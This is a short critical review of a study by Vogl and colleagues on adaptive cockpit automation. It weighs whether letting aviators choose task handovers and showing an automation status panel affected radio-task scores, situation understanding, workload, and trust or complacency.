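The evidence favours letting aviators decide when to hand a task to the automation. When the choice was theirs, they scored higher on the radio task and understood the situation better, with or without the panel. Some of the difference in understanding may come from remembering their own actions, since one question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and aviators who had turned on the automation themselves would be more likely to know. The radio scores may also include periods when the automation was doing the radio task, which would raise them if aviators chose to hand over the task they did worst.

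Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and made multitasking less efficient, and they recommend hiding it during demanding flight. Their averages don't clearly support these conclusions. Multitasking efficiency and anticipation were higher with the panel, but understanding was lower, and the aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed. The recommendation to hide the panel therefore needs more evidence than the one about handovers does.

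They also interpret the shorter time aviators spent looking at the automated fuel task after a voluntary handover as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It could equally be complacency, because the automation was far from perfect and the study did not measure whether aviators missed its errors. Since every session used adaptive automation, the experiment can't show whether adjusting automation to workload is better than leaving it on or off throughout.
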